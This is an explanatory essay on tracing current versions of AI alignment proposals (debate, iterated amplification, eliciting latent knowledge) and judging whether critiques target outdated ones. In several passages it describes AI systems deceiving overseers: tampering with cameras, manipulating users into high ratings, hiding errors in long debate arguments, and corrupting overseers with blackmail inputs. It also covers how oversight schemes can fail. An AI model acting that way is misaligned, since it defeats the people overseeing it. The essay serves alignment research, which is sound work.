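# Criticising alignment proposals that keep changing: outdated targets and who should flag the current version

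## What the three proposals say, and the ways a proposal changes

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their builders and users intend. Researchers often publish a method long before anyone can test it on the systems they have in mind, then revise it in response to objections. A correct criticism of an early paper may therefore be wrong about the version the researchers now defend.

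Debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner, has changed in this way. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea and supported it with a mathematical model whose debaters had unlimited computing power. No real system has that, so a proof about such debaters may not hold for any that a company could train. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added a rule for cross-examining the debaters but kept the assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) then removed it by designing protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps (one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The objection about computing power therefore applies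 to the 2018 paper but not to its 2023 successor, which Irving also co-wrote. A critic can still object to other assumptions in the later paper, such as that the models can write out their reasoning in a form that careful people could in principle check.

### Supervising work that people cannot check

Debate, iterated amplification and eliciting latent knowledge all aim to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly.

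Ordinary training from human feedback needs a person who can either do the task or recognise a good result. People cannot easily demonstrate a backflip through a robot's controls, for example, but they can judge one on sight. For many valuable tasks, people can do neither. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples, and describes such tasks as "beyond human scale". Developers can instead reward something measurable that usually goes along with the real goal, but this stops working when a system pursues the measure hard enough. A system that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

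Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a more everyday example, a model that drafts long contracts. Misplaced commas in legal texts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but nobody could afford to have experts read an entire contract for every training example. The full output of AI agents is also very hard for even an expert to judge directly, according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

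Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system without reproducing its reasoning. Amplification and debate are both meant to make the overseer stronger. Work on eliciting latent knowledge focuses on the model instead. If the model already has information that the overseer lacks, training might get the model to report it.

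### The proposals in their early form

In iterated amplification (IDA, from the longer name "iterated distillation and amplification"), a person answers questions with help from copies of the model being trained. In the 2018 version by Christiano and colleagues, the person splits each question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together make up the amplified overseer. In the distillation step, the developers train the model to predict this overseer's answers, so that a single model learns to give directly what the whole team had to work out. The improved model supplies the copies for the next round. At first the model answers at random and the person does everything alone. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use its answers to handle slightly harder ones. OpenAI's *Learning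 complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person who cannot oversee the whole job can still divide it into attacks on servers, attacks on routers and combinations of the two, and after enough further division can judge whether one line in a log looks suspicious. The method depends on people being able to break up hard tasks in this way.

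In the original version of debate, set out by Irving and colleagues, two debaters see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then decides who gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument to a point that a person can settle, without surveying everything there is to say about the two places. The scheme rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test. If the claim holds, training debaters to win should push them towards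 honesty, and users can later take the model's answer without running a debate.

The mathematical argument depends on the assumption about computing power. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a very long calculation. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains an error, Alice states the result at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. A calculation of a billion steps takes about thirty halvings. With this method, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By just checking proposed answers, the judge could settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. But Alice has to know the true state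 at every midpoint, and in general she can know it only by running the whole calculation.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem more than a method. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, people rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good. A plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal or tampers with a camera can produce footage that looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the model must in some sense have represented the tampering. The problem is to get it to use that knowledge when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. The paper first considers training the model on cases so simple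 that people are sure of the answer, in the hope that honest answers extend to the hard cases. They may not, because a model that reports what a person watching the video would believe gives the same answers on the easy cases as a model that reports what it knows, so both get the same training score.

The early evidence for these methods was thin, and the researchers said so. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The method learned nearly as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, but they noted that this did not show whether people can break up real tasks. Irving and colleagues had two debaters reveal pixels of handwritten digits to a weak image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4%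 to 88.9%. The ELK report proceeds by argument. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, a "breaker" describes a case in which it fails, and the builder tries again, so revision is part of the method. OpenAI likewise presented amplification as being in a "preliminary state".

### Agendas, proposals and versions

An agenda is a continuing research programme with a stated aim, though its methods may change. A proposal is one such method, specific enough to object to. A version is a proposal as a named document sets it out at a given date. For example, ARC's work on ELK is an agenda, training on easy questions is a proposal within it, and the report of December 2021 contains a version of that proposal. A version is superseded once its authors have replaced it or stopped pursuing it, whether or not they have said so.

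People use the name "iterated amplification" for both a general outline and several specific schemes, which causes a good deal of confusion. Christiano's series of online posts, *Iterated Amplification*, presents a general outline into which others can substitute their own algorithms, and suggests that the intuitions behind it may matter more than the scheme itself. Many of the schemes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) use the amplification framework but differ in their parts. In the more concrete 2018 paper, the model learns by predicting the overseer's answers, though it suggests that many important applications would instead involve deriving a reward from the overseer and training the model to maximise it. An objection to learning by prediction applies to the paper's version but not to the reward-based one. If people turn out to be unable to break up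 hard tasks, that would undermine both versions and the agenda as a whole.

Some objections apply to a whole class of proposals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on a model's behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. The theorem still applies when such a strategy is reworded or extended, unless the new version also uses the model's internal workings or aims for less than a guarantee of honesty.

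### Five ways a proposal changes

To illustrate the differences, suppose a research group wants people to supervise an AI system that writes more code than anyone can read. The group proposes that a second model summarise each day's code on one page, and that a human reviewer approve or reject the code based on that page.

A clarification changes the text but not the idea. In its first post, the group writes that the reviewer "sees all the code". Several critics reply that nobody has time to read it all, and the group rewrites the sentence to say that the summary covers all the code. The critics read the post fairly, but their objection never applied to what the group meant.

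Someone then points out that the summarising model could leave out a harmful change. The group responds with a patch, which is a part added to meet an objection. The reviewer now also picks ten files at random and reads them in full. Patches often meet an objection only in part. Here, if the day's work runs to a thousand files and one is harmful, the ten random files will include it about one time in a hundred. Another example of a patch is cross-examination, which was added to debate.

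A replacement keeps the problem and changes the method. The group drops summaries and trains the coding system to attach a computer-checkable proof that each program meets a list of requirements. Complaints about misleading summaries no longer apply, but anyone who argued that reviewers don't know what to look for can say the same about writing the list. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made a change of this kind in 2022. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* keeps ARC's example of the diamond and the cameras but takes a different approach to it.

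Abandonment is harder to see from outside. Two members of the group change jobs, the rest lose interest, and nobody posts a notice. The old page stays online and reads as though the work were continuing. Objections to the proposal may be sound, and useful to anyone tempted to try summaries again, but it no longer has defenders to persuade.

A fork happens when another group develops its own variant. A university team adopts the summary idea but uses three summarising models, so that the reviewer can see where they disagree, while the original group stays with one. The proposal now has two current versions, and a complaint about trusting a single summariser applies to only one of them. Debate has also forked. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) builds on the same theory as the 2023 protocols but uses one AI prover where debate uses two.

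Some revisions are hard to classify as either a patch or a replacement. The 2023 debate protocols look like a patch because they keep the two debaters and the judge, but their rules and proofs are new, so they could also be called a replacement. A critic with an old objection should check which of the objection's premises the change removed.

### Two opposite errors

One error is to criticise a position that nobody now holds. For example, a grant officer who reads in 2026 that debate needs debaters with unlimited computing power might turn down a team whose polynomial-time protocols don't have that weakness, though they may have others. The error also hurts the critic, because researchers who meet an outdated premise early on tend to stop reading and miss any valid points that follow.

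The opposite error is to dismiss a live objection as outdated. Barnes, who had run trials of debate with human debaters, described both outdated and live objections in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. She said many people hear of the proposal and think of how badly political debates go, although her team had long since replaced free-form argument with stricter rules. Those rules seemed to have fixed some problems, such as debaters exploiting ambiguous words. They had not fixed the problem of a dishonest debater building a long argument that contains a mistake the honest debater cannot find. Barnes did not think her team had firmly established that this would happen, but she was pessimistic. A defender who answered every criticism that year with "the rules have changed" would have been right about ambiguity but wrong about hidden mistakes, a problem that *Avoiding Obfuscation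 with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still aimed to mitigate. Anyone who believed the defender would have trusted a method with a known flaw, and a funder would have seen no reason to pay for fixing it.

When deciding whether to trust a proposal, wrongly dismissing an objection is the worse mistake, because it can leave people relying on faulty oversight of a very capable system. That danger is still mostly in the future. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols like these in production. For now, both kinds of mistake mainly waste money and researchers' time, and wrongly rejecting a proposal can waste as much as wrongly approving one.

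Readers who have to make such decisions often depend on summaries. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists live agendas with the standing critiques of each, for new researchers, policy staff and funders. Its compilers say they spent about an hour on each entry. That is enough time to find a well-known objection, but probably not to work out whether the agenda's authors have since answered it.

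## Finding the current version: iterated amplification

Readers often have to piece together a proposal's history from scattered documents to find out what researchers now defend. Iterated amplification (IDA) is a good practice case because Paul Christiano developed it in public over about five years, in blog posts, code, a paper, interviews and replies to readers. Tracing its history takes four steps.

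1. List the author's own documents by date, including code and drafts, and note how the mechanism in each differs from the one before.
2. Look for later comments and interviews. Researchers often change their minds in a reply to a reader and leave the original post as it was.
3. Separate what the author says from what other people say on the author's behalf, and find out whether the author checked their summaries.
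4. Record what the author dropped and kept, and which questions nobody settled.

### From ALBA to the 2018 paper

The list starts in 2016 with ALBA, Christiano's scheme for training an aligned agent in stages. A person first trains an agent to choose the actions that would get the person's best immediate feedback. The agent is faster than the person but makes no better decisions, since the person's feedback defines what counts as good. The person and the agent then work together, which is slower but produces better decisions than either makes alone. Together they give the feedback for training the next agent, and the cycle repeats.

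Christiano also wrote a program, *alba*, to be exact about how the system would work. It runs the scheme with stand-ins for AI capabilities that did not yet exist. His notes on the code list "deal-breaking problems" and say that a powerful AI trained this way definitely wouldn't be aligned, so a critic who proves that the program is unsafe is agreeing with him. He wrote that either someone would fix the problems or it would become clear that ALBA was unworkable.

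The next version took its structure from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. AlphaGo Zero searches ahead to find better moves than its neural network would pick alone, trains the network to pick those moves, and repeats. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano suggested that the same loop could produce powerful and aligned systems if each improvement preserved alignment. He thought that searching for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting a nearly aligned system think for longer might. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explains that the analogy is limited because AlphaGo Zero's search is a fixed algorithm, whereas in IDA a person can decide each time how to use the assistants, much as a chief executive delegates to a team.

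By 2018, a general outline had replaced one specific construction. Christiano liked the outline because it splits a hard problem into two that look easier, amplification and distillation, though he expected one of them to contain almost all the difficulty.

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues filled in this outline with the simplest parts they could test. They used no outside reward, such as the game result AlphaGo Zero can learn from, so the training signal came only from combining answers to easier questions. OpenAI explained that the team had put off using real people because they would complicate the experiment, and had used only supervised learning (training on example answers) in this first test. Someone who reads only the paper could easily mistake these simplifications for the proposal itself.

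People who knew the work well made that mistake too. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) says it is a common misconception that IDA consists only of running an assistant for longer, training a new one to imitate the result, and repeating. In the fuller scheme, imitation mostly gets the new agent started. The assurance of alignment comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which the overseer and its assistants reward the agent for actions they approve of. At random intervals they also question it closely about why it acted as it did, and penalise it heavily if the reasons look subversive. The FAQ's writer had questioned Christiano many times, but earlier drafts still contained serious errors that Christiano asked to have corrected. He endorsed the final text as a reasonable account of his views, so it is better evidence than an unchecked summary.

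The FAQ also describes the problem Christiano was working on most at the time: how to get an agent to explain its own thinking in terms people can follow. ARC's later work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) addresses much the same problem, so the turn to ELK in 2021 was less abrupt than it looks from a list of titles.

### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

In April 2018, William Saunders pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that Christiano's posts supported two different pictures of the overseer in the 2018 scheme, an important distinction that was easy to overlook. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day for each task, reads as much of the material as time allows, and takes requests in ordinary language. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set. It can pass longer material to copies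 of itself but cannot read it.

The limit is this severe for security reasons. Some inputs, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might corrupt an overseer who reads them. A corrupted overseer could pass the same input to others, and the more copies work on a problem, the more likely one of them is to encounter something harmful. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, researchers may be able to verify that none of them would corrupt an overseer.

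Christiano guessed that a set of about 10^8 inputs would probably be safe and one of 10^30 probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 (10^4) words, there are 10^8 possible two-word phrases, so an overseer at the safe end could read two arbitrary words at a time. There are 10^28 seven-word phrases and 10^32 eight-word phrases, so the unsafe size falls between seven and eight words. Ordinary English is more predictable than a random string of words, and Saunders put the range for typical text at 10 to 38 words.

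Since the set of inputs is finite, someone could write down the person's response to each one and replace the person with a lookup table. At a minute per input, a thousand full-time workers could fill in 10^8 entries in about ten months. A table of 10^30 entries would take them 10^22 times as long. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task together should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could.

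The choice of overseer decides which difficulties apply.

| Consideration | High bandwidth | Low bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | One corrupted overseer can corrupt the rest | Checking a small input set should prevent this |
| Breaking up tasks | Pieces that a person can do in fifteen minutes to a day | Pieces a few words long, divided by a method that is itself safe |
| Knowledge people can't put into words | The person can use it | The overseer can't use it |
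| Hard philosophical questions | A competent person may judge well enough case by case | Someone must work out an explicit method in advance |
| Readiness | Researchers could build some version now | Several open problems come first |

A low-bandwidth overseer will translate worse than people do, because people translate partly by feel, with the whole sentence in view, while the overseer sees only small fragments. Christiano accepted this, and thought it enough if the overseer could work out how to use human translators safely. He was more hopeful about recognising images, based on a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One claims that it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees outline the left ear, and so on down to the colour of one pixel, which the judge may look at. He believed that the honest player could win quite easily,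 and that an overseer could follow the same chain upwards from pixels to "cat". He had played the game only three times, which is weak evidence, and even if he was right, the resulting system would not reason as a person does.

Saunders warned against adding up reasons that belong to different variants. A reader may picture the high-bandwidth overseer, find the idea natural, and then gain confidence from Christiano's belief that IDA could work. But Christiano thought the low-bandwidth variant was the most likely to work. Critics can make the same error by objecting that high-bandwidth oversight is insecure, which is why Christiano limited the inputs. Some objections do apply to both variants. If people can't break a task into fifteen-minute pieces, they can't break it into two-word pieces either, so the low-bandwidth variant would also fail.

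Saunders became more nervous about the approach. He said readers could easily miss the update if they hadn't seen the right posts and comments. He also cautioned that he might be misreading Christiano, so his account is good evidence that the two variants existed but weaker evidence of how firmly Christiano preferred one. Christiano had not given up on the high-bandwidth variant, which he thought other techniques might make secure.

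### Learning the prior

In 2020 Christiano turned to a different weakness, which is that a large model may have learned things that people have no reliable way to get out of it. He called this inaccessible information and counted it among the largest remaining conceptual obstacles for both amplification and debate. If the overseer lacks information that the model has, it may approve a plan that it would otherwise reject. *Learning the prior* (2020) describes a way to give the overseer that information.

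Suppose a developer has forecasting questions from past years, with their outcomes, and wants forecasts for the years ahead. Developers usually train a neural network on the old questions and then ask it the new ones. How the network applies what it learned to new questions depends on accidents of training, and its forecasts may not match what a sensible person would conclude from the same data. A person could study the old questions instead, but there may be billions of them.

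Christiano's method searches for a text, Z, that contains the lessons of the data. In the simple version Z is a few pages long and might hold some forecasting models, background assumptions and estimates. People make forecasts on single questions while taking Z as true, and a network f learns to predict what they would say. People also judge how plausible Z is in itself. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

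log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the probability that people give to Z before seeing the data. The sum runs over the old questions x and their outcomes y, and f(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person relying on Z would have given to y. A text scores well if people find it believable and it would have led them to good forecasts. The network f then makes the new forecasts, again by predicting what people who rely on Z would say. Since f only imitates those people and isn't rewarded for accuracy, whatever the system learns about the world has to go into Z, where people can read it.

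A few pages can't hold everything a large model knows, so Christiano wanted to let Z grow to the size of a library. No person could read that much, and amplification or debate would help people use and judge it. IDA therefore remained as one component of the new method. He added a search for background knowledge that the overseer doesn't have at the start. He warned that this search might be much harder than ordinary training, in which case developers would have a reason not to use it.

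In the comments under the post, Christiano told a reader that he had once pictured Z as much bigger than a neural network but no longer did, partly because Barnes had found that long arguments with hidden mistakes were a problem for debate. He now expected Z to be roughly the size of the network's own parameters, and wanted to make the method work first for people with plenty of time to study it. The objection that Z would be impossibly large is therefore sound against the post, but it doesn't apply to the view Christiano held by the time of that comment.

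Daniel Kokotajlo also objected in the comments that training could miss rare catastrophic failures. He imagined a model that learns from N human answers and then answers ten times as many questions in use. If each answer had a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic, the model would have about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy. His post addressed the narrower problem of making sure that the overseer knows enough to tell good behaviour from bad.

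In 2021, Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* gave the method a new name and explained Christiano's mechanism more simply. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded this account for students. It clarified the mechanism without changing it, but anyone who searches under only one of the two names will miss part of the discussion.

### Christiano's answer in 2021

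In 2021 a newcomer who had found the 2018 posts through a beginners' guide asked online whether IDA was still current. They had got the impression from a later article that Christiano had found problems with IDA and moved on to imitative generalization.

Christiano replied that IDA was a plausible way to train superhuman systems but that nobody had fleshed it out. He called it a research direction and not an algorithm because every existing version was unsatisfactory in some way. The two limits he named were inaccessible information and how far an overseer can keep splitting a question into subquestions. The second now seemed to depend on how capable the models are. He had written about some of these issues before 2018, but could not tell then whether they would force a fundamental change or only small adjustments.

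He saw imitative generalization as continuous with IDA. It rests on very similar assumptions and has the same upper limit, which is what a person could work out by delegating to copies of themselves, who can delegate to further copies. Like IDA, it didn't handle every case. He and his colleagues were studying the hardest cases for such methods and would soon write about them. The ELK report, which appeared that December, changed the question from how to teach the overseer what the model has learned to how to make the model report it.

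So the newcomer's question had no yes-or-no answer, because it depended on the version. Christiano had abandoned the ALBA program and moved away from the library-sized Z. He had stopped developing the general outline of IDA but still thought it could work, and the method that followed kept its main assumptions. A critic does better to ask whether anyone still relies on the premise under attack. The objection that people can't break up hard tasks applied to imitative generalization in 2021 as much as to IDA in 2018.

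Some ideas were never complete enough to be superseded. *Notes on Learning the Prior* presents its idea as instructive to work through, not as a finished plan that might or might not work. Christiano took a similar view of his own schemes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he doubted that the eventual algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode one could then write down for IDA. He also said that the proposal itself "doesn't really change that much", and that mostly the state of the argument about it had changed. *Learning the prior* later did alter the mechanism, but his remark is still a good reason to record arguments as well as mechanisms, because a critic can have the right scheme in view and still answer a case for it that its author no longer makes.

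For IDA, the entries under "kept" are more useful. From 2016 to 2021, Christiano kept the idea that a person with AI assistants can oversee a system more capable than that person alone. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), he described approaches to alignment as sets of building blocks, some of which recur across approaches. An objection to a recurring block will still apply after any one scheme is abandoned. The unsettled entries include whether people can divide hard tasks and whether alignment survives repeated rounds of amplification. The FAQ listed the second as an open question in 2018, and none of the later versions resolved it.

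### Iterated amplification in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers had already made variants by the time Christiano gave his answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* adds a safeguard to amplification by imitation: the amplified overseer inspects the model whenever the training target changes. Because this is a separate variant, Christiano's later decisions about his own version could not make it outdated.

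Recent work mostly mentions IDA in surveys of the field. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) lists it among the proposed protocols, but the five earlier experimental studies it describes as similar are all about debate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) mentions it only as related work, and neither paper develops it. In November 2025, a third-party wiki still described IDA as the agenda Christiano works on. He returned to ARC in 2026, but his 2021 reply still appears to be his clearest statement on whether IDA is current.

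At least one paper, *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025), builds directly on IDA's division of tasks but argues that people can't divide complex ones. It proposes using reasoning models instead, which work through a problem at length before answering, and cites evidence that they can learn to split tasks into parts that a human-level AI can solve. This removes the premise that people must be able to break up hard tasks, but it also gives critics a new target, since the model could choose the parts badly or in a way that hides something.

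Google DeepMind works on a closely related method, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls "amplified oversight". When a question is too hard for people to supervise, researchers reduce it to questions they think people can supervise. The aim is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons and had unlimited time to reflect. Someone who tracked only the name "iterated amplification" would wrongly conclude that large laboratories had lost interest in the idea.

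Others have kept the name but loosened its meaning. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls IDA a "broader template" in which a supervisor divides a task among weaker AIs, which is fairly close to Christiano's outline. *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities, emphasizes weaker AIs teaching smarter successors, though it still describes dividing complex tasks into simpler ones. Some people now leave out the division of tasks and use the name for any plan in which each generation of models helps align the next.

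The company Deep Cogito went further in *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025), which announced language models trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" (IDA) and called the method an alignment strategy. The amplification step gives the model more computation, for example by letting it reason at length or sample several answers. The distillation step trains the model to reach the better answers directly. This is close to Christiano's suggestion about letting a system think for longer, but his suggestion depended on the system staying aligned as it improved, and the announcement reports only scores on standard tests of ability. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) applied the method to models of up to 671 billion parameters and compared them with other leading models. These results are evidence about whether the loop makes models more capable, but they don't support the claim that it keeps them aligned,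 so a defender of IDA shouldn't cite them for that.

*SAGE-32B* (2026) has even less in common with the original. Its "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline trains a small model on five million examples of a larger model using software tools, and on deliberately wrong tool calls that the small model must learn to reject. The teacher is a stronger outside system, whereas in IDA it is a person helped by copies of the learner. IDA is meant for cases where no trustworthy stronger teacher is available.

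The loose usage affects arguments about whether IDA could ever work. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats IDA as a dead end from the 2010s, because its writer thinks such systems would never become powerful enough to matter much. The post still tries to rescue Christiano's starting idea of an agent that does only what its supervisor would approve of. A commenter replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open mathematical problem, and on that basis doubted both the writer's view and Eliezer Yudkowsky's older case against IDA. This reply works only if GPT-5.4 Pro counts as an IDA system. It might under Deep Cogito's definition, which requires only a cycle of harder thinking and retraining, but under Christiano's, one would first have to show that a person working with copies of the model had overseen its training.

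## Telling which version a critique attacks, and whether it misrepresents

A critic who writes that iterated amplification can't work may mean the ALBA program, the 2018 paper or the general outline behind both. The target of a critique is the version its premises describe. A reader has to identify the target before judging whether the critique is fair, and four kinds of evidence help.

A critique's citations are the easiest evidence to check when identifying which version it attacks. They show which texts the critic knew, and the critic can't have finished before the newest of them appeared. The critique's premises are better evidence, because people sometimes cite a recent paper and then argue against the scheme they remember. These premises are whatever must be true of the proposal for the argument to work. For example, the objection that a blackmail threat could corrupt an overseer assumes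 that the overseer reads whole messages, so it targets the high-bandwidth variant of IDA, whatever the critic cites.

Critics who know a researcher often respond to something the researcher said in person, which readers can't look up and which may have been a passing suggestion. Readers can at least note when the conversation took place and which of the critique's premises depend on it. When a critique was written matters more than when it was published, since a draft can go unpublished for months while the proposal changes.

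### Yudkowsky's challenges to capability amplification

All four kinds of evidence matter for a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 19 May 2018 he published a set of challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal, with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs. He had written the text two months earlier, on 16 March, and barely edited it before publishing. It names ALBA and the post *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* as its subject, but much of the argument relies on Yudkowsky's memory of conversations with Christiano.

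Yudkowsky said that he might have Christiano's view wrong, and he did not claim he could pass an Ideological Turing Test for it. Passing means explaining an opponent's position so well that listeners can't tell the explanation from a real supporter's. Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, though not with the account of his current beliefs. Readers therefore have to ask of each objection both whether the difficulty is real and whether the approach Christiano was defending at the time faced it.

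One passage was out of date before it appeared. Yudkowsky asked how developers could trust a powerful AI to predict people faithfully when it might slip in harmful predictions. He recalled Christiano suggesting a million different predictors, so that at least one would be honest, with tests against real people wherever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky assumed that the system sends a quadrillion messages and that corrupting a billion of them is enough to do harm. A dishonest predictor then has to move only one part in a million of its probability from true messages to corrupt ones, so each check against a real person lowers its odds by only one part in a million. Fourteen million checks would lower its odds by a factor of about 1.2 million, which is roughly enough to rule out a million such predictors. Each check takes a day of someone's thought, so fourteen million would take one person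 about 38,000 years.

Christiano replied that he had suggested the large group of predictors only as one possible approach, in response to Yudkowsky asking how anyone could solve the problem at all. He had since become pessimistic about it and now put more hope in proving things about a model (verification) or looking inside it (transparency). He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and thought even a tenfold one almost certainly would be. The objection about the slowdown therefore applied to an idea that Christiano had raised in conversation and no longer favoured.

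### Exact imitation of humans

Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea that an AI could imitate a person exactly. An exact imitation of a good person would be as well-intentioned as that person, whereas an AI that learns to win the person's approval might learn to manipulate them. Exact imitation would also avoid what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Developers can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. A faithful copy of a trustworthy programmer wouldn't add anything like that.

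He started from the premise that the scheme's safety depends on this exactness. He argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than the person has, because the imitator needs all of that person's abilities as well as its own. People are much smarter than pocket calculators, but they can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Developers would therefore need a superintelligent AI, which nobody would yet have aligned, before they could take the first step. A weaker AI could produce a rougher imitation, but then the protection might disappear. If the imitation is only good enough that people can't tell it from a human, it could still do any harm that people can't detect.

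Christiano accepted most of this but rejected the starting premise. He agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he thought it implausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He hoped to rely on informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer sees enough of a weaker agent's thinking to notice when an action has a hidden purpose. He also wanted methods for finding situations in which an agent would behave badly, or for proving that none exist. The imitations could then make many mistakes, as long as they never worked towards a harmful goal.

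The objection fails as a criticism of the approach Christiano was defending, but it is still a good argument against imitation with no other safeguard. Yudkowsky had noticed that Christiano didn't seem to be advocating perfect imitation, so he also argued against rougher versions, and Christiano thanked him for allowing for the alternatives. The exchange also gave later critics a better target, because Christiano said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible.

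### Whether alignment survives aggregation

Amplification combines many limited helpers into a more capable system, and Yudkowsky argued that the system may be misaligned even if every helper is aligned. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole produces sensible replies in Chinese. If the conversation is about ordering food, the person can't ask for their favourite dish, because they don't know what the symbols mean. In the same way, well-meaning people who each operate a small part of a machine can't steer it towards good ends if none of them understands what it is doing.

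As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano's scheme worked like an arrangement Christiano had described in one of their conversations, in which people who each live for a single day pass work to one another and nobody sees the whole. As a test case, Yudkowsky asked how helpers who know arithmetic and can learn algebra within their day could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that can't be understood without calculus. Perhaps they never would, or they might do it by blindly carrying out the steps of some larger program, in which case their good intentions would not influence what that program was for.

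He didn't think the comparison with AlphaGo Zero helped, because the result of each game keeps that system aimed at winning. He instead imagined a network whose Go moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer, and a second network that learns to jump straight to the first one's later state. Without game results to correct the networks, repeating this process can only take them as far as the original network would have got by running indefinitely. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he thought this was good enough because he expected people to reach adequate answers eventually.

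Christiano also denied that his case rested on the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole. Yudkowsky had called that claim a straw assertion and asked what narrower claim Christiano would make instead. Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization of these kinds, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. But he agreed that aligned agents can still produce unaligned optimization together, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can divide intellectual work into parts, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

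This objection stands because Christiano didn't dispute that the helpers lack a view of the whole, and though he named a condition that would make the system safe, he didn't show how to meet it. But Yudkowsky hadn't shown that meeting it was impossible.

### One setting for all the variables

Yudkowsky's broadest complaint would still apply even if Christiano could answer each objection separately. Whenever Yudkowsky raised a difficulty, Christiano seemed to resolve it by specifying some feature of the scheme in a way that made another difficulty worse, and this happened with several features.

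| Feature | Choice that eases one difficulty | Difficulty that it makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| How long each imitated person thinks | Months or years, so that they can master hard subjects | Training needs many examples, and nobody could collect enough month-long ones |
| How close the imitation is | Nearly exact, so that it keeps the person's good intentions | The AI that learns to imitate may already have to be superintelligent |
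| How the AI learns about people | Only from fixed examples, in case it would misuse a chance to ask questions | It can't ask about the cases that would teach it most, so it needs more examples |
| How many people supply examples | Millions, so that tests can expose dishonest predictors | Developers may be able to vet only about a hundred people |

Suppose that hard subjects take at least a month to master and that data collection allows each person at most a day. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, but no length of time meets both. More generally, a defender may be able to remove each difficulty by changing some feature of the scheme, even if no single version removes them all. Anyone who claims that the scheme works should therefore describe one version that specifies every feature.

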